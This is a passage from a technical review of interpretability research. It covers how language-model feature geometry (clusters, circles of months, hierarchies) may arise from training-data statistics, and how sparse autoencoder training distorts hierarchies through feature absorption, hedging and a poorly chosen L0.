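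The post argues that the copy would be worse than the original. It would contain the same features on the same inputs, but its directions would lack the original's relations to one another, and a model could do less with it. Copying the SAE's decoder matrix would reproduce every direction exactly, but because the matrix is a large table of numbers that nobody understands, this would explain the space no better than copying the model's weights explains the model.

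The neighbourhoods and splits described above are evidence that placement matters, but the post gives particular weight to the days of the week, whose representations lie on a circle in calendar order. The fact that all seven are days could explain a high similarity among them, but not their order.

This argument supports the map view by ruling out one alternative, that the arrangement is an accident of packing, but it does not establish that the arrangement is a hierarchy. The post considers a tree built from successive splits, in which the distance between two features might measure how differently the later layers process them, and notes that such a tree could hardly explain a circle. It allows that there may be no general theory and that each shape may need its own explanation. It also warns of a streetlight effect, since circles are easy to see in two dimensions and researchers may have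 noticed the simplest shapes and missed the rest. Some later work has moved further from single directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), for example, locates meaning in the structure that latents form together.

The weak point of the argument is the step from structure in the directions to structure that the model uses. The claim that a model could do less with the copied space is plausible, but the post reports no experiment that tests it by rearranging the directions and measuring the damage. The post also acknowledges that a dataset contains far more structure than any current model uses, and that a method of analysis can bring out structure the model has not learned to compute with.

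## The view that clusters come from correlations in the training data

Clusters among features might simply reflect the statistics of the training data. Words such as "guitar" and "album" tend to appear in the same passages. If a network has too few dimensions to give every word its own, it can give these two words similar directions with little added error, because the interference between them arises mostly when both words are present and raises two readouts that should be high anyway.

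### Correlated features in toy models

Elhage and colleagues tested how correlations between features change their arrangement in toy networks. In a correlated pair, the two features were always active or inactive together, though their strengths varied independently. In an anticorrelated pair, at most one feature was active on any input.

With two correlated pairs and two dimensions, the trained networks placed the features of each pair at right angles. They placed anticorrelated features in opposite directions. With three correlated pairs, the six directions formed a hexagon, with the features of each pair next to each other. When the features were more common, the networks merged pairs, storing only the sum of the two features. All three pairs merged when each was active on 25% to 50% of inputs, and none merged at about 5% or less.

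These networks therefore placed correlated features close together only when they could not keep them perpendicular. In a larger run with two sets of ten correlated features and ten dimensions, the features within each set were nearly perpendicular and overlapped with features in the other set. A semantic cluster has the opposite arrangement, with related features close together.

The synthetic data help explain why. If a pair is rarely active and each strength is uniform between 0 and 1, the correlation between the two features is about 0.75, and their difference carries about one eighth of the pair's variance. A network that drops the difference cannot tell the two features apart. Text has a richer pattern of correlation, in which thousands of words vary with far fewer topics. Words can share the dimensions for those topics and still have distinct directions.

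### How interference can help reconstruction

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, worked out when interference helps. They used the same autoencoder as Elhage and colleagues. Before the bias and the ReLU, its readout for feature $i$ is the signal $\|w_i\|^2 f_i$ plus the interference $\sum_{j\neq i} (w_i\cdot w_j)\, f_j$. A classical result gives the best solution without the ReLU, in which the matrix of inner products $P = W^\top W$ projects the data onto its top $m$ principal components. These are the $m$ perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, where $m$ is the number of dimensions in the bottleneck. Here $f$ is measured from its average, which the bias supplies.

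Suppose the covariance matrix of the features has rank at most $m$, so that the data vary along no more than $m$ independent directions. The projection then leaves every input unchanged:

$$f_i = \sum_j P_{ij} f_j = P_{ii} f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} P_{ij} f_j$$

Moving the signal to the other side gives the interference:

$$\sum_{j\neq i} P_{ij} f_j = (1-P_{ii})\, f_i$$

The interference is exactly the part of the feature that the signal does not supply.

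In the smallest case, two features always occur together at the same strength $t$ and share one dimension, with weights $w_1 = w_2 = 1/\sqrt2$. The stored value is $\sqrt2\,t$, and each readout is $\sqrt2\,t/\sqrt2 = t$, so the network rebuilds both features exactly. Half of each readout is the feature's own signal and half is interference from the other feature. The squared weights sum to 1, compared with 2 if each feature had its own dimension with weight 1. The method fails if the strengths differ, as they could in the earlier toy data. For example, strengths of 0.8 and 0.4 are both read out as 0.6.

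Two features with the same direction are merged rather than clustered, but a third word is enough to show how words can be close and still distinct. Suppose sports passages contain "goal" and "fans", music passages contain "fans" and "album", and other passages contain none of the three. These data need only two dimensions, and the projection is

$$P = \frac13\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & -1\\ 1 & 2 & 1\\ -1 & 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

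with the words in the order goal, fans, album. The direction for "fans" lies between the other two, 60 degrees from each. In a sports passage, "goal" and "fans" each have a signal of 2/3 and receive 1/3 from the other, which makes 1. "Album" receives −1/3 from "goal" and 1/3 from "fans", which makes 0. The interference completes the words that are present and cancels for the one that is absent.

Networks should adopt such solutions when they are trained with weight decay, a standard penalty on the sum of squared weights. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires each direction to have a length of about 1, so the squared weights for $d$ features sum to about $d$. For a projection onto $m$ dimensions, the sum is only $m$, so weight decay favours the projection most strongly when $m$ is much smaller than $d$. Real data only approximately fit into a few dimensions, so some harmful interference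 remains, and a ReLU with a negative bias can remove part of it.

However, features can have similar directions without being correlated. Shi and colleagues cite Tom McGrath's calculation for two independent features in one dimension. When both are important and often active, their weights can also end up near $1/\sqrt2$. The network has no bias, so it cannot subtract the averages, and two feature strengths that are never negative have a positive average product even if they are independent.

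### The bag-of-words experiments

Prieto and colleagues tested the idea on real text in which they knew the features. They used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and kept the 10,000 most frequent words after removing common function words. Each input was a list of 10,000 ones and zeros showing which of these words appeared in 20 consecutive records (lines or paragraphs). This format, called a bag of words, omits word order and repetition. They trained the autoencoder to compress and rebuild these lists, using about 1.6 million of them.

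With 200 dimensions, a two-dimensional UMAP map of the word directions showed groups such as verbs, proper names and sports. The science region contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology, although the model was not trained to produce a hierarchy. The groups were weaker at 800 dimensions and reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, as the argument about weights predicts. The maps alone are weak evidence of separate clusters, for the same reasons that maps of SAE latents are. The researchers also tried t-SNE and PaCMAP, but these methods, like UMAP, emphasise preserving neighbours.

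Their measurements of individual words are stronger evidence. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members were too rare to have nearly independent dimensions. When one of these words was the only word in the input, the network hardly reconstructed it. On real passages, it recovered more than half of the variance in each. For 81% of the validation passages containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved its reconstruction. When such words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and ReLU suppressed the false positive.

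Not every word worked this way. The paper calls superposition linear if a decoder without a ReLU can recover a feature, and non-linear if only a non-linear decoder can. In a network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition, with half the variance as the threshold for recovery. The account therefore does not require every feature to benefit from its neighbours.

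Words can also cluster when the network represents them badly. The maps showed meaningful groups even among words for which the network recovered less than 30% of the variance. It had learned roughly which topic each word belonged to without storing much about the word itself. So a sensible neighbourhood is poor evidence that a network precisely represents the concept at its centre.

### Circles with and without correlated inputs

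The months of the year show that correlations can produce a shape as well as a cluster. In WikiText, January appears more often with February and December than with August. Principal components analysis of the twelve month columns in the data places the months on a circle in calendar order, and the autoencoder's directions for the months also form a circle in that order. A linear decoder recovered 98% of the variance in the months, and no two of their directions were perpendicular, so they were in linear superposition. The direction for "Christmas" lies near December's, and December helps the autoencoder reconstruct "Christmas". When all twelve months are present, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel.

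The circle disappears when the network has enough dimensions. In a synthetic version with twelve features correlated in a ring, autoencoders with fewer than six dimensions learned the circle. Those with six to ten arranged the features in opposite pairs, and those with twelve gave each feature its own perpendicular direction. Among the real words, the months lost their structure at a smaller size than the Roman numerals did.

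However, networks also learn circles when their inputs are uncorrelated. Prieto and colleagues trained one network to add numbers modulo 113 and a second to predict which of eight compass directions leads from one American city to another. Each pair of numbers or cities appeared only once, so no two were correlated as inputs. The first network learned a circle, and the second learned a map from which a linear probe recovered held-out cities' coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.98.

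To account for this, they distinguish presence-coding features, which indicate whether something is there, from value-coding features, which store a quantity such as a longitude or the cosine of an angle. A set of presence-coding features has a meaningful arrangement only if correlations and limited space produce one. Value-coding features always form a shape when plotted, because the quantities define it. The city network clearly uses its map, since its accuracy was 98% at first, 93% when only the coordinate directions remained, and 22% when the researchers removed those directions.

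The cities were uncorrelated as inputs, but the correct answers depended on their locations, so the map still came from the data. The contrast between inputs and answers is less sharp in a language model trained to predict the next word. Its correct answers are also words in the text, so both sources of structure are statistics of language.

### From bags of words to language models

Interference between January and February can help in a bag of words because both can appear in it, but a language model processes one token at a time, and a single token cannot be both months. Elhage and colleagues found that features which never occur together take opposite directions, so if the toy results carried over directly, the months would be pushed apart at the token where a month appears. Later layers are closer to the bag-of-words setting, because the model has by then copied information from earlier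 words into the current activation. Prieto and colleagues found clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer, the architecture behind most language models, but they trained it to report which words had appeared so far, which is still a bag-of-words task.

Next-word prediction is another way the data could shape the geometry. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses an idealised model in which the vector for each context can vary freely during training. The directions of the word and context vectors converge to ones determined by which words follow which contexts in the data. Two words that follow exactly the same contexts would then have the same direction, even if they never appeared together. This explanation does not need constructive interference, and it resembles the one Bricken and colleagues gave, that features are close because they call for similar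 outputs.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the circle of months from word statistics and compared it with real models. Their theory covers word-embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from how often words appear near each other. These models approximately store the leading eigenvectors of the matrix

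$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

where $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ is the frequency with which $i$ and $j$ occur together. The entry is zero for words that co-occur as often as chance predicts and 0.67 for words that do so twice as often.

Suppose $M_{ij}$ for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar, so that it equals $C(i-j)$, counting around the year. Multiplying $M$ by a wave that goes round once a year then returns the same wave, rescaled:

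$$\sum_j C(i-j)\,e^{2\pi \mathrm{i} j/12} = \Big(\sum_d C(d)\,e^{-2\pi \mathrm{i} d/12}\Big)\, e^{2\pi \mathrm{i} i/12}$$

The upright i is the square root of −1. The real and imaginary parts are a cosine and a sine, which place the twelve months evenly on a circle. Faster waves are also eigenvectors, but they have smaller eigenvalues when co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance, so the circle dominates. A similar argument predicts an open curve for historical years. The researchers found the predicted shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in language models' internal activations.

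They then removed every co-occurrence between two months from the Wikipedia statistics, and the months' embeddings still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words are seasonal, so how often each month appears with them still reflects its place in the year. For example, "ski" appears more often with December than with August. This result rules out the simplest version of the view, in which two features are close only because they occur together. It supports a broader version, in which many words vary with the same hidden quantity, here the time of year.

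In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extended the argument to other symmetries. The co-occurrence of two celestial objects should depend on the angle between them in the sky, which predicts patterns called spherical harmonics, the counterparts on a sphere of sines and cosines on a circle. They found these patterns in the activations of five of the seven language models they examined. Word statistics from four astronomy books recovered the objects' true positions with an average cosine of 0.55.

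Hierarchies can arise from word statistics too. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) found that the average co-occurrence of two words falls roughly exponentially with their distance in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. They proved that, given this decay, the leading eigenvectors separate broad branches before narrow ones.

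An example with four words, bird, fish, flower and tree, shows why. Each word has an association of 1 with itself, $a$ with the other member of its branch (animals or plants) and $b$ with each member of the other branch. In the matrix of these associations, the pattern $(1,1,-1,-1)$, which separates animals from plants, has eigenvalue $1+a-2b$. The pattern $(1,-1,0,0)$, which separates bird from fish, has eigenvalue $1-a$. The broad split has the larger eigenvalue whenever $a$ exceeds $b$. With $a=0.4$ and $b=0.1$, the eigenvalues are 1.2 and 0.6, so a network that can represent only one of the two splits does best with the broad one.

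Nava and Wyart found the predicted order in word2vec embeddings and in the unembedding vectors of Google's Gemma 2B, which the model uses to score each possible next token. In both, the match was much better than with shuffled labels. Their statistical model also reproduced the finding by Park and others that the step from a parent concept to its child is nearly perpendicular to the parent, so that finding need not reflect a special mechanism for hierarchies.

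Together, these papers are strong evidence that the statistics of text are sufficient to produce circles, maps and hierarchies like those in language models, but weaker evidence that they are the actual cause. Karkada and colleagues removed co-occurrences from a word-embedding model, where their theory applies directly, rather than from the training text of a language model. Unembedding vectors are also a favourable test of the theory, because each token has the same vector in every context. Activations change with context, and Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes more regular from layer to layer, which their theory does not explain.

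The results also concern words rather than SAE latents. If related words have similar activations, an SAE trained on those activations will probably learn similar decoder directions for them. We would then expect latents that activate together to have similar directions, as Li and colleagues found in Gemma, but we couldn't predict from any of this how close two particular latents should be.

### Whether a statistical origin rules out use

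Nava and Wyart write that hierarchical organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Karkada and colleagues, whose theory is very similar, say that representations matter because models exploit their geometry. These positions are compatible because a structure's origin does not determine whether the model uses it. Word statistics could produce a circle during training, and later layers could then learn to use it. But if the same circle appears in word2vec, which has no later layers, its presence in a language model is not by itself evidence that the model computes with it.

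Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, represents months on a circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that it answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving round the circle. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from such questions into ordinary addition problems, the model gave the pre-conversion sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The model forms this sum at layer 18, but the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that position until layers 22 to 25.

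The same model can also use one structure but not another of the same kind within a single prompt. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences saying that the time from month A to month B was the same as the time from month C to a month the model had to supply. They separated the final token's activation into parts that depend on one month, on two jointly or on all three. Each two-month part was clearly organised by the interval between its months, and control experiments suggested that this organisation could arise just from the months appearing together. Of the three intervals, only the one from A to B is needed for the answer. Removing the part for A and B in the middle layers sharply reduced accuracy, while removing either of the other two-month parts barely changed it. Replacing the A-to-B interval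 with a different one shifted the model's answer towards the corresponding month, so the model was using the organisation by interval.

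## The view that sparsity training distorts hierarchies

An SAE can also create or hide structure by itself. Its training rewards using few latents on each input, but describing a hierarchy accurately takes many. A spaniel is also a dog, a mammal and an animal, so four latents should be active on text about a spaniel. The SAE can use one latent instead of four by building the broader concepts into the spaniel latent. On this view, a dictionary can misrepresent how broad and narrow concepts are related even if the model has a clean direction for each.

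### Why one latent costs less than two

Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" with perpendicular unit vectors $w_{\text{animal}}$ and $w_{\text{dog}}$. Its activation is $w_{\text{animal}}$ for an animal that is not a dog and $w_{\text{animal}} + w_{\text{dog}}$ for a dog. A faithful SAE has one latent for each direction. On a dog, both latents are active at strength 1, so the L1 penalty is proportional to their sum, 2.

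Now let the dog latent's decoder direction point along the diagonal between the two:

$$d_{\text{dog}} = \frac{w_{\text{animal}} + w_{\text{dog}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

This latent can reconstruct the dog activation alone, at strength $\sqrt2$, so the L1 penalty is about 1.41. The animal latent then fires only on animals other than dogs. If half of all animals are dogs, the average L0 on animals falls from 1.5 to 1. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so the one with the diagonal latent has the lower training loss.

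The encoder can easily keep the animal latent inactive on dogs. If the latent's encoder direction is $w_{\text{animal}} - w_{\text{dog}}$, its inner product with the activation is 1 for other animals and 0 for dogs.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect and proved that an SAE can reach it in small steps, each of which lowers the loss. Let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The animal latent's encoder direction is $w_{\text{animal}} - \delta w_{\text{dog}}$ and the dog latent's decoder direction is $w_{\text{dog}} + \delta w_{\text{animal}}$. On a dog, the animal latent has strength $1-\delta$ and the dog latent has strength 1, which gives

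$$(1-\delta)\,w_{\text{animal}} + \big(w_{\text{dog}} + \delta\, w_{\text{animal}}\big) = w_{\text{animal}} + w_{\text{dog}}$$

The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$. The expected sparsity penalty is $p_{\text{dog}}(2-\delta) + p_{\text{other}}$, where $p_{\text{dog}}$ and $p_{\text{other}}$ are the shares of inputs that contain a dog and another animal, and it falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. The proof lets the dog latent's decoder direction grow longer than 1, which would normally be a way to lower the penalty artificially. But if the length is fixed at 1, the penalty on a dog input is $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1.

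Trained SAEs behave as the proof predicts. Chanin and colleagues generated activations from four perpendicular features and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) could occur only with another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the decoder direction of the child's latent became the sum of the two feature directions. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features. BatchTopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty, also show absorption, because using one fewer latent for one feature lets them use another latent to reconstruct a different feature.

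Absorption changes how a hierarchy looks in the dictionary. In the example, the model's directions for animal and dog have a cosine similarity of 0, but the corresponding latents have a cosine similarity of 0.71. If a cat latent absorbs the animal direction in the same way, the dog and cat latents have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The SAE then forms a tight cluster from features whose directions are perpendicular in the model. The probability that the animal latent is active when the dog latent is active also falls from 1 to 0. Someone comparing decoder directions would therefore group these latents as a family, even though they would look unrelated from their co-activation.

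### The first-letter experiment

To look for absorption in language models, Chanin and colleagues needed a hierarchy in which they knew every parent and child. They used spelling, where "starts with S" is a parent of "short" because every occurrence of "short" starts with S. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that listed example words with their first letters and then asked for the first letter of another word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at that last word. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, and it shows whether the activations contain the information and in which direction.

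For each letter, they then found the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. No SAE's latents identified first letters as well as the probes did. In SAEs with a low L0, these latents seldom fired on words with the wrong first letter but missed many with the right one, while the reverse was true in SAEs with a high L0.

In one SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, a latent that looked like a good detector of words starting with S did not fire on "short", but a latent for the word "short" did. The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main S latent's. However, it fired about five times as strongly as the main latent normally does, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly weakened the model's preference for the answer S, but had no significant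 effect when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from it. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from the "short" latent.

The researchers turned this kind of case into a metric with five steps:

1. Find the latents that detect the letter. Train a classifier on the single most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on, as long as each addition raises its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) by more than 0.03. This step allows for harmless splitting, such as separate latents for "L" and "l".
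2. Collect the test words on which none of these latents fires but the probe identifies the letter correctly.
3. For each of these words, estimate how much setting each latent to zero would lower the model's score for the correct letter relative to its average score for the other letters.
4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.
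5. Divide the number of absorptions by the number of words whose letter the probe identifies correctly.

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. The absorbing latent typically had an effect above 6, while every other latent's effect was well below 0.5, so the exact threshold in the fourth step should matter little. The metric probably undercounts absorption, because it ignores cases where several latents share the parent's direction or the parent latent fires weakly. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. In later layers, the model has already copied the first letter to the position where it will answer, so changing the original word's activation has little effect.

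They applied the metric to the public Gemma Scope SAEs for this model, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and a wide range of L0. They also trained their own SAEs on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, using L1 penalties for both and also TopK for Llama. They found absorption in every SAE they tested. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones, and it showed no obvious pattern by layer.

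*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found the same trends across seven SAE designs, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 from 20 to 1,000. Its version of the metric also counts partial absorption and absorption by several latents together. Absorption worsened with dictionary size in every design, though only slightly in one that trains nested dictionaries, and it lessened as L0 rose. Size probably has this effect because a larger dictionary has more latents for particular words, and each can fire in place of a parent latent on some inputs. If so, enlarging a dictionary will not by itself repair its hierarchies, although the rival view that latents are mixtures predicts that lost parents eventually return.

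### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

Smaller dictionaries have a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reports that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features into the latents it has. This happens because reconstruction error is lower when a latent represents several features approximately than when it represents one exactly.

The simplest case is an SAE with only one latent for both animal and dog. Suppose that 30% of inputs contain an animal that is not a dog, 10% contain a dog and the rest contain neither. If the latent points exactly along the animal direction, it reconstructs other animals perfectly but misses the dog part of every dog, for an average squared error of 0.1. The best single direction is

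$$d = 0.96\,w_{\text{animal}} + 0.29\,w_{\text{dog}}$$

With this direction, the error on other animals is small and the error on dogs is much smaller than before, so the average error falls to 0.07. A person reading the latent's top examples would probably label it "animal", though it has a dog component that the model's animal feature lacks.

Hedging can occur without a hierarchy. The researchers trained single-latent SAEs on two features and varied only the correlation between them. When the features were independent, the latent matched the more common one exactly. When they were positively correlated, the latent also included a component of the other feature unless the L1 penalty was strong. When they tended to exclude each other, the latent included a negative component of the other feature. No L1 penalty prevented this, because a negative component does not make the latent fire more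 often.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure towards sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Relation between the features | Parent and child | Any correlation |
| Latents | One for each feature | Too few, so one feature has none |
| Encoder | The parent latent stays silent when the child is present | The latent responds to both features |
| Decoder | The child latent includes the parent's direction | The latent includes part of the missing feature |
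| Larger dictionary | More absorption | Less hedging |

One test for hedging in language models adds 64 latents to a trained SAE and continues training both the original and the enlarged version. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose the parts that the new latents now represent. Hedging is measured as how far the old decoder directions move along the new ones, minus how far they move along random directions. In SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was much greater in those with 4,096 or fewer, but it did not reach zero at any size.

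The researchers added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and it came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction tracked "rel", an HTML attribute used in links to style sheets and other files. The broader latent had apparently carried part of the narrower concept until that concept had its own latent.

No dictionary size avoids both hedging and absorption. Hedging mixes narrow concepts into broad latents when the dictionary is small, and absorption mixes broad concepts into narrow latents when it is large. Both effects can make the decoder directions of related latents more similar than the model's own directions for the corresponding concepts.

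### The effect of a wrong L0

L0 can cause the same problem at any dictionary size. *Sparse but Wrong* begins with five perpendicular features, with an average of two active per input. The first feature is positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. The researchers then initialized a second SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each gained a component of the first feature. When the researchers made the correlations negative, these latents gained a negative component of it instead.

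This happens for a reason similar to hedging. When an input contains more features than the SAE is allowed active latents, the SAE can reduce its error by mixing into each active latent a little of the features that usually accompany it. In a larger example with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. The usual practice of preferring the SAE with the lowest error at a given L0 would therefore reject the correct dictionary. The paper proves that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so training moves away from it.

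An L0 that is too low degrades every latent, while one that is too high also produces mixed latents but leaves many others correct. An SAE that started training at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 still learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 and rose to 11 never fully recovered.

One can find the right L0 by training SAEs at several values and choosing the one with the lowest average absolute cosine similarity between latents. In the example with 50 features, the average was lowest at an L0 of exactly 11. In SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near this point also did best at identifying labelled concepts from a few latents. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so by this measure they are too sparse.

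The method is better at ruling out low L0 values than at finding an exact one, because some of the curves are nearly flat over a wide range. A single L0 may also be too high for some latents and too low for others. Other measures favour lower values. For example, Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents were most accurate at an L0 of 25 to 100, depending on the layer. The features in the main toy examples are also perpendicular by construction. If a language model places related features close together, the correct dictionary will have similar latents too, and the average similarity cannot show how much of that similarity comes from the model.

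Low L0 might also explain the lobes that Li and colleagues found in Gemma. Their SAE had an L0 of 41, while *Sparse but Wrong* found the lowest average cosine at an L0 of 200 to 300 for the same layer of the same model. If latents that fire together gain parts of each other's features, they will also have similar decoder directions, which is the relation the lobe tests detected. Repeating those tests on SAEs with different L0s would show how much of the relation depends on L0.

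### Latents as sets of inputs

The discussion so far has been about directions, but people usually interpret a latent by reading the inputs on which it fires. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, therefore define a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies, and compare it with the set of inputs that activate a latent. If $F$ stands for a latent's set and $C$ for a concept's, then:

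- In splitting, several smaller sets replace a broad one, $F \approx F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_r$, with almost no overlap between them.
- In a hierarchy, $C_{\text{child}} \subset C_{\text{parent}}$, so ideally $F_{\text{child}} \subset F_{\text{parent}}$ as well.
- In absorption, some inputs in $C_{\text{child}}$ lie outside $F_{\text{parent}}$.

Sparsity conflicts with hierarchy because separate sets need only one active latent per input, while nested sets need at least two wherever the child is present. Pressure towards sparsity therefore favours splitting nested sets into separate ones. In SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, the probability that a parent latent was active given that its child was active rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then 0.99 as L0 increased. At low L0, the child absorbs the parent. At intermediate L0, the two are nested. At high L0, latents are active on so many unrelated inputs that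 the nesting means little.

The same framework shows how a hierarchy can appear where the data have none. The researchers trained SAEs on overlapping clusters of points in a plane, with no cluster a parent of any other. For each cluster, they took the latents that fire on the whole cluster and found the region where all of them are active. The regions for inner clusters covered 92% to 95% of the clusters just outside them, while those for outer clusters covered only 70% to 73% of the clusters just inside. Judged by which latents fire, the inner clusters therefore look like parents of the outer ones. This happens because a ReLU latent fires on everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a latent that fires on an inner cluster often also fires on whatever lies beyond it.

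Zhang, Lin and colleagues also went back to the first-letter task, using 36 of the SAEs from SAEBench. In one with about 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40, the latent for S missed 682 test tokens that start with S, and other latents absorbed 486 of them. Given the latent's recall of 0.77, that is roughly 16% of all the S tokens in the test. A single latent accounted for 306 absorptions. It fired on the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including "RestController", and only 56% of its tokens started with S, so it was not a latent for one word or even for one kind of S word.

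This was typical. Of 7,067 absorbing latents, 99.99% were neither broader nor narrower than the parent latent. That figure is partly a matter of definition, because a latent that fires where the parent does not cannot be narrower than the parent. Better evidence is that about half of the tokens on which absorbing latents fired did not start with the letter. The researchers conclude that absorption can be a competition between two overlapping concepts, in which the SAE uses the more specific one where both apply. Sparsity can still explain why only one latent fires, but the absorbing latent is often not a child of the parent in the way that dog is a child of animal.

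### What a tidy tree of latents can mean

If sparsity distorts hierarchies, a clean-looking tree may mislead in ways that depend on how it was built. A tree based on co-activation omits every child that has fully absorbed its parent. For example, the feature families that O'Neill and colleagues found could include only children that still fire together with their parents. The parents that appear may just be latents that fire very often, as Cao and colleagues found.

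Zhang, Lin and colleagues measured how much the parent latent's breadth matters. They looked for pairs in which at least 70% of the tokens that activated one latent also activated a broader one, the parent. When the parent fired on fewer than 1% of tokens, 70% of the tested pairs were real cases of a general and a specific concept, such as news media and the names Reuters and CNN. When the parent fired on more than 10% of tokens, only 3% were. So dictionaries contain genuine hierarchies, but 87% of the narrower latents lay under a broad parent.

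Conversely, hierarchies of human concepts rarely appear among the latents. The researchers took pairs such as "starts with st" and "starts with s", and matched each concept to the latent that activates on the fewest tokens while still covering at least 70% of the concept. Across 58,104 comparisons, the tokens that activate the narrower concept's latent were a subset of those that activate the broader one's in only 0.8%. In 39%, both concepts matched the same latent. In another 29%, the two latents were not nested. For example, "tw" matched the latent for W, because that latent responds to a W near the start of a word and activates on fewer tokens than the latent for T.

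A tree based on decoder directions has the opposite weakness, since absorption can produce clusters from perpendicular features. Such a cluster is still evidence that one concept implies the other in the data, because absorption in the simplest toy model affected only the parent and child, not the independent features. Chanin and colleagues suggest recovering hierarchies from the mismatch that absorption creates between encoder and decoder directions. But the distance between two absorbed latents is a poor measure of the distance between the model's own features.

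### Objections to the evidence

First letters form an unusual hierarchy. Each letter is the parent of thousands of words, many of which have strong latents of their own, and a word's first letter seldom helps predict the next word. An SAE may therefore absorb first letters more readily than "animal". The results also depend on how well the model can spell. On the metrics that rely on labelled concepts, Karvonen and colleagues found substantially different patterns in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. They suspect that this model represents spelling and similar concepts more weakly.

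Hierarchies of meaning provide some evidence of distortion. Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared word lists, such as weekdays and months, with broader groups, such as time. In 60% of cases, the latent for the list was not nested in the latent for the group, compared with 13% for random subsets of the group. However, 12% of these pairs were properly nested, a far higher share than among the spelling concepts, so hierarchies of meaning may survive somewhat better.

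Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied families of nouns from WordNet, but they use "absorption" for nearly the reverse effect, in which one shared parent direction replaces the children. In their model, each child's direction is the parent's plus a private part of length $\alpha$, and $k$ children are active at once. Coding every child costs $\lambda k$, where $\lambda$ is the price of an active latent. Coding only the parent costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$, so it is cheaper when

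$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With one active child, using the parent alone never gives a lower loss, so the result hardly applies to a token that means only "dog". On families set aside for a final test, decoder directions in Pythia-160M followed the predicted order, with correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. The researchers had chosen a different statistic for each layer after examining other families, and when they applied the layer-6 statistic to layer 11, the result was no better than for randomised families. The study supports the general idea that the sparsity penalty shapes families of latents, but it did not test whether parent latents fail to fire.

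Probes are also an imperfect reference. A probe finds whatever direction best predicts a label, and the label may not match a single feature of the model. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) gives the example that "is the letter L" might really be "is a capital L or a lower-case l". The absorption metric allows for that split, but not for a model whose concept has different boundaries. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that many letter latents responded to a letter near the start of a token. The latent for B, for instance, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". Only 5% of letter-SAE pairs had a latent that closely matched the letter.

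Some failures to fire are due to the label rather than the SAE. Only 19% of the tokens that the letter latents missed were cases of absorption. Others were words whose first letter the model represented weakly, including many Indonesian verbs. The absorption metric excludes most such misses, because it counts a miss only if another latent can be shown to supply the letter. The metric is more reliable as evidence that absorption happens than as a measure of a dictionary's accuracy.

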